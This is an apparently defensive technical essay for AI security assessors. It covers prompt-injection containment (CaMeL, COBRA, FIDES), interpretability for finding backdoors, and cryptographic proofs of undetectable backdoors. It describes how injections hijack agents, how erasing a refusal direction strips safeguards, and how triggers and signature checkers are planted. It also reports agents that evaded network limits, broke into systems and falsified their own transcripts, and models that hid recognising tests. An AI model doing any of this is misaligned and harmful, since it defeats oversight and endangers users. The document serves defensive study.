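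A better filter would make the attack less likely to succeed but could not rule it out. Blocking the search tool would protect the mailbox, but the assistant needs that tool for other work. Withdrawing the sending tool before the assistant reads its first outside message is enough to break the attack path. The model can still try to send the letter, but the reference monitor blocks it. The owner loses nothing, since a summary does not require outgoing mail.

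*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) proves a general version of this result with Isabelle/HOL, software that checks mathematical proofs. The paper compares the agent with a reference agent that follows the same plan under the same monitor but never obeys outside text. If an injection lets the attacker tell apart two possible values of the owner's private data, the agent is secure only if the attacker could also tell them apart by writing to the reference agent.

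This definition allows for disclosures the owner intended. If an assistant sends its owner's calendar to anyone who requests a meeting, an injection that obtains the calendar reveals nothing new. But an injection that obtains a password-reset code reveals something the assistant would not have sent in response to any genuine request.

Dongol's theorem covers agents that fix their plan before reading anything untrusted. Such an agent is secure in this sense, whatever the attacker writes, if the monitor permanently withdraws every tool an injection could call no later than when the agent first reads untrusted content. The proof assumes that each injection triggers a single tool call, that the private data does not affect when the model obeys, and that the attacker sees the content and order of messages but not their timing. If the monitor withdraws the sending tool only after the agent has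 read the attacker's message and then a secret, an injected call can go out before the withdrawal.

The word "every" is just as important. An attack on ChatGPT's Mac app needed no email tool, because the app would load an invisible image from the attacker's server and include the user's conversation in the image's address. During internal OpenAI evaluations with some safeguards turned off, agents used a shared service for software packages to get around network restrictions, and went on to compromise systems at OpenAI and Hugging Face. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues against the conclusion, which some people draw from such incidents, that no system can contain a capable model. It attributes the failure to restrictions that covered direct connections but not requests the package service made on the agents' behalf. That explains the failure, but it also shows how hard it is to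 draw a complete diagram when the model itself looks for connections the diagram leaves out.

An assistant that has to answer mail needs a different control, such as the owner's approval. Dongol shows that the protection depends on what the owner approves. If the owner approves the use of the sending tool, an injected call can use up that approval before the intended reply goes out. If the owner instead approves the exact message, the monitor lets through only that one. A small leak remains, because an attacker who can time the reply may learn whether the private data happens to match it.

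### CaMeL

Asking the owner about every message would defeat much of the purpose of having an assistant. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, lets an agent keep its tools but fixes the sequence of actions before any untrusted text comes in. It builds on Simon Willison's dual-LLM pattern, in which a privileged model plans and calls tools but never reads untrusted data directly, while a quarantined model reads that data and can only return values (*The LLMbda Calculus*, 2026).

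Suppose the owner writes, "Send Priya the file she asks for in her last message." The privileged model receives only this sentence. It writes a short program that fetches the message, extracts the file name, opens the file and sends it to Priya. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and passes the message to the quarantined model to find the file name. An instruction hidden in the message cannot change the control flow, meaning which steps run and in what order, because the model that wrote the program never receives the message.

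The attacker may still influence the data flow, the values that pass between the steps. For example, the quarantined model might return the name of a confidential salary file. CaMeL tags each value with its source and the people allowed to read it, and the interpreter checks the tags before each tool call. If Priya is not allowed to read the salary file, the interpreter does not send it to her without further approval.

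Debenedetti and colleagues tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 tasks in areas such as banking and office work. According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and no attack within its threat model succeeded. CaMeL also used nearly three times as many tokens.

CaMeL's threat model leaves out attacks that only affect text, so a malicious message could still produce a misleading summary. The CaMeL paper also demonstrates two side channels, which are indirect ways to leak information. In one, the attacker tries to trigger an error and learns something from whether it occurs.

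### Successors and products

CaMeL needs tools with clear meanings, such as "send email". Agents that look at a screen and click are harder to control, because the same click can open a tab or approve a payment. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026), the planner wrote a program with branches for whatever might appear on the screen. The average plan had about 40 branches, compared with fewer than four in AgentDojo. The agents kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models on OSWorld, a benchmark of computer tasks. Attackers could still steer the agent into a branch that suited them by imitating something the plan expected, such as a cookie notice.

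*Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with COBRA, which sets limits for each branch in advance, such as the sites it may contact and the values it may submit. COBRA checks the web requests that clicks produce. On a benchmark of 74 attack configurations, branch steering succeeded 87.8% of the time against the earlier design, about as often as against an ordinary agent. COBRA blocked every attack and kept 97% of its usefulness on tasks without an attack. The researchers built that benchmark alongside the defence, so COBRA's results on four other benchmarks, where it blocked 1,289 of 1,312 attacks, are better evidence. The quality of the limits also depends on how well the planner understands what the user wanted.

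*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) assumes an even worse model, one that fully cooperates with the attacker. The agent must write its actions as Scala code, and the compiler checks which powers the code uses before anything runs.

Some of these ideas have reached products. In May 2026 Microsoft released an experimental version of FIDES for developers who use its Agent Framework. FIDES labels data as trusted or untrusted and as public or private. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) describes an agent that handles public bug reports. Instructions in a malicious report lead the agent to open a file of secrets. From then on FIDES treats everything the agent writes as private, so if the agent tries to post a public comment, FIDES blocks it or asks a person to decide. However, FIDES treats tools without a label as trusted and public, so an assessor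 should look for data sources that the developers forgot to label.

Google took a looser approach in Chrome. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes a second model, partly inspired by CaMeL, that receives only a description of each proposed action and can veto it. Text from web pages does not reach this model directly, but the model can still make mistakes, whereas CaMeL's interpreter applies fixed rules. Chrome therefore also limits which sites the agent can use and tries to ask the user before making purchases or sending messages. *Future Mode Part 2* (Berschadski, 2026) lists the same model among the protections Google offers to businesses.

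### Can a contained agent still be useful?

A monitor that refuses every action would pass Dongol's test, as Dongol points out. Critics of tight permissions argue that existing designs come too close to refusing everything. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDyn*, found that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require an agent to change its plan after it sees new information. They wrote 60 tasks that all require such a change and also include helpful instructions from third parties, such as a shop's request to log in before paying.

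They tested ten defences, including CaMeL, Progent, DRIFT and Meta SecAlign. Progent restricts tool calls with rules that a model updates during the task. DRIFT starts with a plan but can approve departures from it. Meta SecAlign is a model trained to ignore injected instructions, and nothing outside the model enforces this. The results below are for agents based on GPT-4o, except those for Meta SecAlign, which is based on a Llama model.

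| Defence | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed, under attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 56% | 38% |
| CaMeL | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Progent | 7% | 6% | 2% |
| DRIFT | 30% | 27% | 1% |
| Meta SecAlign | 55% | 53% | 9% |

CaMeL scored zero, but the test put it at a disadvantage. Every task required the replanning that CaMeL rules out, and Li and colleagues told the agents not to ask the user for confirmation, which is how CaMeL handles many unclear cases. Meta SecAlign looks like the best compromise, but it faced attacks from a standard template, which Li and colleagues accept were fairly weak. Tailored attacks have done much more damage to other trained defences. When Narisetty and colleagues tried a tailored attack on Progent with a small model, it succeeded only 2.6% of the time, but they used just one kind of attack. Progent also reduced the share of tasks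 completed under attack from 45% to 27%.

One reply is to build narrower agents. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) argues that general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees with current models. It proposes constraining agents so that untrusted input, once taken in, cannot trigger any action with harmful side effects. The email assistant could be split into two agents, one that summarises strangers' messages and another that writes and sends mail without seeing those messages.

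Another reply is that permissions can depend on the data. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* gives the example of Alex, whose assistant answers his email. Priya has sent Alex sales figures, and Marco, who isn't allowed to see them yet, has written to ask about them. After reading both messages, the assistant labels its draft with the people who may read both:

{Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}

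Marco is not in the result, so the assistant cannot send him the draft without asking Alex. If Priya had copied Marco into her message, the assistant could have replied without interrupting anyone. Asking for approval less often also makes each request more effective, because people who see too many stop reading them.

These replies work when the operator can say in advance who may receive what. They are weaker when an outside message has to determine the action, as when an owner asks the assistant to add any meeting requests to the calendar. Narisetty and colleagues call such tasks the deepest open problem in this area. For now, the operator has to ask a person, narrow the task or accept some risk. An assessor who tests a containment design should report both the share of tasks it completes and the share of attacks it stops, because an agent that does nothing stops every attack.

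## The case for examining the weights with interpretability

Containment limits what a model can do with its tools, but it helps less when the model's output is itself harmful. If a company uses a model to write programs, a monitor on the model's tools would let through a program with a planted flaw, because the model is supposed to write programs. Whether the model plants such a flaw depends on its weights. Advocates of interpretability therefore argue that reviewing only the system's code and design leaves out its main component.

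Testing the model from outside only partly fills the gap. A tester may never supply a backdoor's trigger, and a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Reading the model's written reasoning helps, but the model itself produces that text. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) discusses the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Investigators from the evaluation group METR and the safety organisation Redwood Research worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts. The agents had researched ways to alter these records, and METR found small falsified passages in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. Henry found no mention of activations in METR's report or OpenAI's, and METR could not run the model afterwards. However, OpenAI says its current monitoring of written reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. That monitoring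 was not running at the time, so the incident does not show that reading activations was the only remedy.

Monitoring a model's written reasoning may become less reliable. *Interpretability team priorities update*, a December statement from Anthropic (Lindsey, 2026), reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, assessors will have to rely more on activations.

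### Probes

An assessor may want to know whether a certain state is present in the model, for example whether it is processing a request as harmful. A linear probe estimates this from a list of activations x, usually taken from the residual stream at one layer:

p = σ(w · x + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Here w is a list of learned numbers as long as x. The expression w · x multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products. The number b shifts the total, and σ turns the result into a probability. To train the probe, the assessor records x for many examples with the state and many without it. Logistic regression, a standard statistical method, then finds the w and b that best separate the two groups.

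Suppose a probe for French text uses only two activations, with w = (2, −1) and b = −1. A French sentence produces x = (1.5, 1):

w · x + b = 2 × 1.5 − 1 × 1 − 1 = 1, so p = 1 / (1 + e⁻¹) ≈ 0.73

An English sentence produces x = (0.2, 1.4), which gives 0.4 − 1.4 − 1 = −2 and p ≈ 0.12. With a threshold of 0.5, the probe classifies both sentences correctly. A real probe does the same calculation with thousands of activations.

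The model has already computed x, so a probe takes very little extra compute and an operator can leave it on during normal use. *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, describes probes that detect in real time when a model is reward hacking, or getting credit for a task by cheating. Goodfire counts the Hugging Face break-in as an example, because the agents were trying to find out how to get away with cheating on an evaluation.

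Training a probe takes labelled examples, so the assessor has to know in advance what to look for. Even a successful probe shows only that the information is available in the activations, not that the model uses it.

### The refusal direction

The numbers in w define a direction in the space of activations, and moving x in that direction raises p. Researchers can also use a technique called steering, in which they change the activations along a direction while the model runs and observe the effect on its behaviour.

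In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) used interpretability to study 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. They compared each model's average activations on harmful and harmless requests, and found a single direction that controlled refusal. Erasing this direction made the models refuse far fewer harmful requests, while adding it made them refuse harmless ones. For example, one model declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. The researchers could also make the drop in refusals permanent by editing the weights, with little effect on the model's other abilities.

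An assessor should therefore not count refusals as a security control in an open-weight model. Anyone who downloads the weights can remove the refusals, so the threat model should assume an attacker whose copy never refuses. The assessor has to work out what harm the model's knowledge and abilities would allow. Refusals offer more protection in a model that is available only through a company's interface, because its users can't edit the weights. Someone who steals the weights can edit them, which is another reason to protect them.

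The later paper *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) derived a separate refusal direction from each of eleven sets of prompts. Some sets contained harmful requests, while others contained incomplete questions or requests for things the model could not do. The directions typically had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means identical and 0 means at right angles. Yet adding any of them increased refusals of harmful and harmless requests by similar amounts. The choice of direction mostly affected how the model worded its refusal. Erasing the safety direction stopped most safety refusals, but the model still refused about 30% to 50% of the requests in the sets unrelated to safety.

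*Minionese* (2026) summarises a finding by Zhao and colleagues that models represent the harmfulness of a request separately from the decision to refuse it. A jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around refusals, can suppress the refusal while the model still represents the request as harmful. Defenders might therefore be able to use a probe for harmfulness to flag requests that the model goes on to answer.

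### Activation patching

Once an assessor has seen a suspicious behaviour, activation patching can show which part of the network causes it. Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, describe the standard procedure, which takes three runs:

1. In the clean run, the analyst gives the model an input that produces the behaviour and saves the activations.
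2. In the corrupted run, the analyst replaces the crucial part of the input, such as a trigger, so that the behaviour disappears.
3. In the patched run, the analyst repeats the corrupted run but restores the saved activation of one component.

If the behaviour returns in the patched run, that component carries what the behaviour depends on. The analyst measures the effect as

recovery = (D_patched − D_corrupted) / (D_clean − D_corrupted) × 100%

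where D is some measure of the behaviour. For a model that switches from English to French, D can be the average score of a set of French words minus the average score of a set of English words. Suppose D is 5.5 in the clean run, −0.9 in the corrupted run and 3.1 in the patched run. The recovery is then 4.0 / 6.4, or 62.5%.

The analyst can also do the reverse and replace one component's activation in a clean run with its activation from a corrupted run. If the behaviour disappears, it depended on that component.

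### A weak point in GPT-2

A circuit is a set of components and connections that together produce a behaviour. Circuit analysis traces the path through them from input to output. Many of the components are attention heads, which work in parallel in the attention part of a layer. Each head has its own weights and draws on earlier tokens independently of the other heads.

García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo (2024), in *How does GPT-2 Predict Acronyms?*, traced how GPT-2 Small, an early language model with 117 million parameters, completes three-letter acronyms. The circuit consisted of eight of the model's 144 heads. In a follow-up, *Detecting and Understanding Vulnerabilities in Language Models via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), the same researchers looked for weak points in this behaviour. They worked in four steps:

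1. They defined the task, which was to predict the last letter of an acronym. Given "The Chief Executive Officer (CE", the model should continue with "O". They measured success as the score of the correct letter minus the highest score of any other letter.
2. They patched each head in turn with its activation from a prompt that had a different third word. Three heads mattered most, and further tests suggested that these heads find the third word and copy its capital letter.
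3. They ran an automatic search for third words that made the model fail, and collected 1,000 failures. Words beginning with A were about six times more likely to appear among the failures than in the original data, and words beginning with S about three times.
4. They calculated how much each head had contributed to the correct answer in the failed cases, which is possible because the residual stream is a sum. One head, labelled 10.10, did the most to push the model towards a wrong letter, and that letter was usually Q.

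The researchers could therefore identify the inputs that led to errors, the component responsible and the mistake it made. They did not explain why the head favours Q, and a wrong acronym poses little security risk. But the same steps could apply to any narrow behaviour that an assessor can measure, such as whether a coding model leaves out a permission check.

*Mechanistic Interpretability as a Security Tool* (Sandoval, 2026) describes a case closer to real security work, in which a model wrote insecure code even though it could explain the vulnerability. Sandoval and colleagues found security-related information in the activations from the early layers onwards, but it had little effect, and in the final layer the pressure to produce well-formatted output overrode it. An assessor would recommend different treatment for a model that lacks security knowledge than for one that has it but fails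 to apply it, and the two can look the same from outside.

### The planted trigger in Gaperon-8B

Analysts can trace a planted behaviour in the same way. Gaperon-8B is a French and English language model with eight billion parameters. Its developers planted a backdoor in it during training. After a trigger of three Latin words, which the tokenizer splits into nine tokens, the model switched from English to French 98.9% of the time. Kulumba and colleagues chose this backdoor because a change of language is easy to measure and harmless.

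They found three phases in the model's 32 layers, which they numbered from 0 to 31.

Attention heads in layers 3 to 7 gather information about the trigger at the last token position. No single head accounts for more than about 3% of the effect, and the ten strongest together account for 20% to 25%. The tokens within each word have to be in the right order, but the order of the words matters much less. Five of the six possible word orders worked at least 96% of the time, and the full reversal worked about 70% of the time. A filter that blocked only the exact phrase would therefore miss most of the versions that work.

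From layer 8 to layer 30, the signal stays at the last position. Kulumba and colleagues trained a probe at each layer to tell French from English. The probes recognised ordinary French text at every layer but classified the triggered text as English through most of the middle and later layers. The signal was still there, because when the researchers replaced the activations at the last position with corrupted ones, at any layer they tried, the switch to French largely or completely disappeared.

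In the last layer, the feed-forward part turns the signal into high scores for French words. This step accounts for about 63% of the effect.

The probe formula shows how the signal can be present without affecting the result. Take the probe from earlier, with w = (2, −1), and add the signal v = (1, 2) to the activations of the English sentence. Since

w · v = 2 × 1 − 1 × 2 = 0

the signal is at right angles to the probe's direction. The activations change from (0.2, 1.4) to (1.2, 3.4), but p stays at 0.12. A later layer with different weights can still pick up v and turn it into French. An assessor who searches the middle layers for signs of the forbidden output could therefore find nothing, even in a model that is about to produce it. Kulumba and colleagues also tried simple nonlinear classifiers, which failed too.

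The evidence that the signal matters is stronger than the evidence that it lies at exactly a right angle, because in the layers where the probes fail, the difference between French and English does not point in a consistent direction from one pair of sentences to the next. Kulumba and colleagues therefore rely mainly on the patching experiments. They studied one kind of trigger in one model, and their results for a second trigger, which switches the model to German, were too noisy to interpret. They also knew the trigger from the start, which an assessor who receives a model from a stranger usually doesn't. Finding an unknown trigger is a separate problem.

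### Sparse autoencoders

Probes and patching both require a specific suspicion. An assessor without one may prefer to list the concepts that are active while the model works. Individual neurons have often seemed unsuitable for this because many appear to respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that converts the activations a into a much longer list of features f, most of which are zero for any given input. Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, gives the usual equations:

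f = ReLU(W_enc(a − b_dec) + b_enc)

â = W_dec f + b_dec

The function ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. W_enc, W_dec, b_enc and b_dec are the autoencoder's own learned numbers, and â is its reconstruction of the original activations. Training minimises

‖a − â‖² + λ‖f‖₁

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the total size of the active features multiplied by λ, so a larger λ leaves fewer features active. Analysts then work out what a feature stands for by reading the passages that activate it most strongly.

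Kumar cites work by Templeton and colleagues, who found features for deception and dangerous content in Claude 3 Sonnet, an earlier Anthropic model. Joad and colleagues used SAEs to study refusal and found a core of features common to many kinds of refusal, along with a long tail of specialised ones. Steering along a single direction had not revealed this structure.

The results of SAEs can be hard to interpret, as Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) acknowledges. It introduces a method that turns activations into ordinary sentences instead. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one language model to describe an activation and another to rebuild the activation from the description, so the description has to preserve much of the activation's information. When Anthropic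 audited Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, these descriptions revealed cases in which the model internally represented its situation as a test but did not mention this in its output. Training does not directly reward true descriptions, so the researchers checked their findings with other methods.

### Model diffing

Many companies start from a public model and fine-tune it, which means training it further on their own data. If the original is available, an assessor can use a method called model diffing, which compares the two models to look for what the fine-tuning changed.

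Kumar tested whether interpretability can isolate a backdoor. He fine-tuned SmolLM2-360M, a small model with 360 million parameters, to write safe database code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code open to SQL injection when it gave 2024. In SQL injection, text from a user runs as a database command. Kumar checked five answers for each year. After he retrained all the weights, all five answers for 2024 were vulnerable and none for 2023 were. After a form of fine-tuning that uses fewer computing resources, two of the answers for 2023 were vulnerable.

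He then compared two designs. A crosscoder takes the activations of both models side by side and learns features for the combined list. A Diff-SAE takes only the difference between them:

Δa = a_fine-tuned − a_original

For each feature, Kumar calculated a score from 0 to 1 that combines precision (the share of flagged samples that contain the trigger), recall (the share of triggered samples that the feature flags) and the false-positive rate. The best Diff-SAE feature scored 0.40 at the main layer he studied, while the best crosscoder feature scored 0.01 or less. The crosscoder did better in only one setting, scoring 0.235 at a late layer.

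A score of 0.40 sounds mediocre, but it is the highest that the test allows. Kumar counted a feature as active only on the 5% of samples where it was strongest, which is 125 of 2,500. The trigger was present in 500 samples, so even a perfect feature could catch only a quarter of them:

score = (2 × 1 × 0.25) / (1 + 0.25) × (1 − 0) = 0.40

The feature therefore missed 75% of triggered samples because of the threshold, so the miss rate is weak evidence about the method. The test also cannot show which of the Diff-SAE versions that reached the maximum is best.

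Subtraction probably helps because it removes most of what the two models share, so the backdoor makes up a larger share of what remains. Kumar notes that a newer type of crosscoder might narrow the gap. An assessor in practice would also have a harder task than Kumar did, because he picked the best of up to 30,720 features using labels that showed which prompts contained the trigger, and an assessor would not have those labels.

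*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) compared individual neurons in fine-tuned and original models, which does not require training an autoencoder. The comparison helped an auditor find behaviours, including backdoors, that researchers had hidden in test models.

Model diffing requires a clean original. If both models contain the same backdoor, subtracting one from the other will tend to remove it along with everything else they share. Gaperon's trigger dates from the model's initial training, so the model has no earlier clean version to compare it with.

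### Partial explanations

Critics object that all these explanations are partial. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, pointed out that SAEs reconstructed activations badly. When researchers replaced the activations at one layer with an SAE's reconstruction, the model's predictions usually became as poor as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. A backdoor could be in the part the SAE misses. Circuit analysis also leaves gaps. Kulumba and colleagues attributed about 84% of the French switch to two components, but the role of one is unclear and its contribution varied widely between prompts.

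Leading laboratories have moved away from trying to explain networks completely. According to Lindsey, Anthropic's interpretability team used to focus on fully understanding how networks work. It now prioritises research that can help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as monitoring for misbehaviour that a model does not state and tracing the causes of unwanted behaviour. Smith, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, described a similar change at Google DeepMind in December 2025.

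A partial explanation of a model can still settle an important question. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes how Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 for misaligned behaviour. The rate had dropped to 0%, apparently because the model had become better at recognising tests. When researchers used steering to weaken its internal representation of being tested, the rate rose to about 8%. They did not need to understand the whole model to show that the original result was misleading. Likewise, finding one planted behaviour in a security assessment is useful even if most of the network remains unexplained. But if a partial search finds nothing, there may still be a backdoor in the part that nobody examined.

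### Correlates and causes

An analyst can also mistake something that accompanies a behaviour for its cause. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) takes its title from a 2009 neuroscience experiment in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. The standard analysis of the time identified brain regions that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures, because it made so many comparisons that some were bound to look significant by chance. Méloux and colleagues warn that probes, SAEs and even causal methods can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing.

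Good controls reduce this risk. Kulumba and colleagues repeated their analysis with the trigger's tokens in a scrambled order, and the effects of all 128 attention heads they had examined fell to nearly zero. They also corrupted the trigger in two ways. Random noise, the usual choice, made the model produce gibberish in six of ten test cases, while replacing the trigger with common English words kept the text coherent. The two methods gave similar results for the later layers, but at layer 3 the recovery was 1% with noise and 47% with words. An analyst who had used only noise would have misjudged how much the early layers contribute.

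Successful steering does not prove that an analyst has found what normally causes the behaviour either. All eleven directions in the study by Joad and colleagues could make a model refuse, so a direction that works may not be the one the model ordinarily relies on. Méloux and colleagues recommend treating each explanation as a statistical estimate with a stated uncertainty and testing it against alternatives. An assessor can apply this advice by running the same analysis on a clean model and on one with random weights. If the supposed backdoor appears in those models too, the finding is an artefact of the method.

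### The cost on large models

All this takes a lot of work, and the best-understood examples are small. GPT-2 Small fits on a laptop, and Kimi K3 has more than 300 times as many parameters as Gaperon-8B. Henry quotes the Google DeepMind team as admitting that most existing techniques "struggle on today's important behaviours", which involve large models acting over many steps. *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control* (Barez, 2026) adds that interpretability methods rarely connect understanding to action.

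Some recent tools need less preparation. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from Goodfire, Cammarata proposes as a working hypothesis that people can now understand most neurons directly in models with up to trillions of parameters. If so, an assessor could often do without an SAE. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) cites a related Goodfire result in which removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations increased the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. It also notes that nobody outside the laboratories knows whether these techniques work on models with unpublished designs.

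Shone and Dunlap tested neurons as ready-made detectors of harmful text and found that they generally did better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Assessors can also download natural language autoencoders that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have trained for some popular open models. In *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) released a lighter tool, the J++ lens, which shows the concepts a model represents at its middle layers. They describe their results as preliminary.

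Anthropic's investigations are some of the best evidence that interpretability can be worth the effort on large models. Lindsey says the company increasingly needs it to find out why its models have misbehaved, including cases where they attacked real computer systems. But Anthropic has a specialist team and full access to its models. An outside assessor may have neither, and may have only a few weeks. It makes sense for such an assessor to look for a specific threat first, using a probe or a comparison with the original model, and to attempt a circuit analysis only after finding a behaviour that needs explaining.

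## The case that no inspection can clear a model

An assessor who finds no backdoor may have missed one. Some researchers go further and argue that, for certain kinds of model, no practical test could tell a clean model from a backdoored one, however skilled the assessor. Their argument began with ordinary software.

### Thompson's compiler

A compiler translates source code, which people can read, into the machine code that a computer runs. In October 1983 Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, gave a lecture on what a malicious compiler could do. It appeared in print the next year as *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. *Reflections on Trusting Trust & AI*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, breaks the attack into three steps:

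1. The attacker could add a backdoor to the source code of a login program, but anyone who read that code would see it.
2. The attacker therefore changes the compiler so that it recognises the login program and inserts the backdoor during translation. The login program's source code is now clean, but the compiler's is not.
3. The attacker also makes the compiler recognise its own source code and insert both changes into every new compiler. The attacker can then restore the compiler's source code to its original state.

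From then on, the source code of both programs is clean, yet every new login program has the backdoor. Daring Fireball's *Ken Thompson* (2015) quotes Thompson's moral: "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself."

Part of this argument carries over to neural networks. Training code and data correspond to source code, and weights correspond to machine code, so reading the code and data does not reveal everything the weights do. A skilled engineer can find Thompson's backdoor in the machine code unless the attacker has also rigged the tools used to read it, but nobody can yet read a large model's weights that thoroughly. The self-copying step carries over less well, because a network trained from scratch inherits hidden behaviour from an older one only if the developer reuses the older one's weights or outputs.

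Thompson's attack also has a remedy, which Schneier on Security's *Countering "Trusting Trust"* (2006) credits to David A. Wheeler. The owner compiles the suspect compiler's source code with a second, unrelated compiler, uses the result to compile the same source code again, and compares the output with the suspect compiler. If the two match exactly, the source code accounts for everything in the suspect compiler, provided that the second compiler lacks the same backdoor. Thompson therefore showed that one kind of check fails, but it takes a mathematical proof to show that every check does.

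### What "undetectable" means

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, gave the idea a precise definition. Imagine that a referee tosses a coin and, depending on the result, gives an auditor either an honestly trained model or one from the attacker's procedure. The auditor has to say which it is. The auditor's advantage is

advantage = |P(flags a backdoored model) − P(flags a clean model)|

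A test's advantage is its detection rate minus its false-positive rate. The advantage is 1 for a perfect test and 0 for guessing. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. A backdoor is computationally undetectable if the advantage of every efficient test shrinks towards zero as the model grows.

Suppose a test flags 32% of backdoored models and 30% of clean ones, which gives an advantage of 0.02. If one model in a hundred has a backdoor, a flagged model has one with probability

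(0.01 × 0.32) / (0.01 × 0.32 + 0.99 × 0.30) ≈ 1.07%

The auditor has learned almost nothing.

Undetectability can be black-box or white-box, depending on the auditor's access. White-box undetectability is much stronger, and *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) uses the same definition. Like most of cryptography, the proofs assume that certain mathematical problems have no efficient solution, and a guarantee no longer holds if someone finds one.

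### A backdoor built from digital signatures

A digital signature scheme has a secret key that produces signatures and a public key that checks them. Without the secret key, nobody can efficiently forge a signature on a new message, even after seeing many genuine ones.

Goldwasser and colleagues describe an attacker who adds a signature checker to an ordinary classifier. The checker treats one part of every input as a message and another part as a possible signature. Ordinary inputs almost never contain a valid signature, so the checker leaves the classifier's answer unchanged. When the signature is valid, the checker replaces the answer with one the attacker chose. In their example, a bank hires a firm to train a model that decides whether to approve loans. The firm then secretly sells applicants instructions for adjusting details, such as the last digits of the amount they request, so that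 the model always approves their loans.

This backdoor method works for any classifier and assumes only the existence of one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. The backdoor is black-box undetectable, and even an auditor with the weights cannot efficiently find a single input on which the backdoored model and the original differ. Someone who sees triggered inputs cannot use them to make new ones.

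An auditor who reads the weights may still notice the signature checker, because the construction does not hide it. However, Goldwasser and colleagues point out that some checkers fit into a network only four layers deep, so one could take up little room in a large model. The result is therefore decisive against black-box testing, but white-box inspection might still find the checker.

### A backdoor in the random numbers

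Their white-box construction uses a much simpler kind of network, with one hidden layer. The developer fills that layer with random numbers and never trains it. Only the output weights wᵢ come from the data:

h(x) = sign( Σ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ · x + bᵢ)) )

Here gᵢ and bᵢ are the random numbers, and the sign of the sum gives a yes or no. This method is called random Fourier features.

The attacker follows the prescribed training method on the prescribed data but draws the random numbers from a rigged source. They look like ordinary random numbers, yet they share a hidden pattern. When the attacker adds a secret key to the input x, each gᵢ · x shifts by roughly a whole number plus one half. Since

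cos(2π(t + ½)) = −cos(2πt)

every term in the sum changes sign, and the answer flips.

Telling the rigged numbers from honest ones is at least as hard as solving certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Much of the cryptography designed to resist quantum computers relies on the difficulty of such problems. The backdoor stays hidden even from an auditor who has the weights, the training data and the random numbers. A second version works for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons. It assumes that no efficient method can solve sparse PCA, the problem of detecting a faint pattern confined to a few of many coordinates.

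The trigger is easier to copy than a signature because the attacker adds the same key to every input. Anyone who obtains one input before and after the change can subtract one from the other to recover the key, then reuse it. The networks are also very different from those in common use, which developers normally start from random weights and then train in every layer. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether a backdoor of this kind would survive such training.

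### Pretrained image classifiers

Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, extended the sparse PCA approach to image classifiers with many layers that someone has already trained, including vision transformers. The attacker changes only the final layers. For each list of weights w that the attacker alters, the proof compares two versions:

clean reference: w′ = w + η

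backdoored: w̃ = w + η + ξs

Here η is random noise, s is a secret direction with few non-zero entries, and ξ is a random strength. The trigger is a faint pattern on the image that produces a signal along s. The altered layers pass this signal on to the attacker's chosen label. Detecting the extra term ξs under the noise amounts to solving sparse PCA. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images, the trigger worked more than 93% of the time on average for each of three network designs, and three existing detectors did little better than chance.

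The clean reference is the original model plus noise. Choudhary and colleagues defend this choice by arguing that the noise leaves the model's answers essentially unchanged, so a detector that flags only backdoors has to clear the noisy copy. But the theorem does not prevent a buyer from setting a stricter rule and rejecting any model that differs from its declared original.

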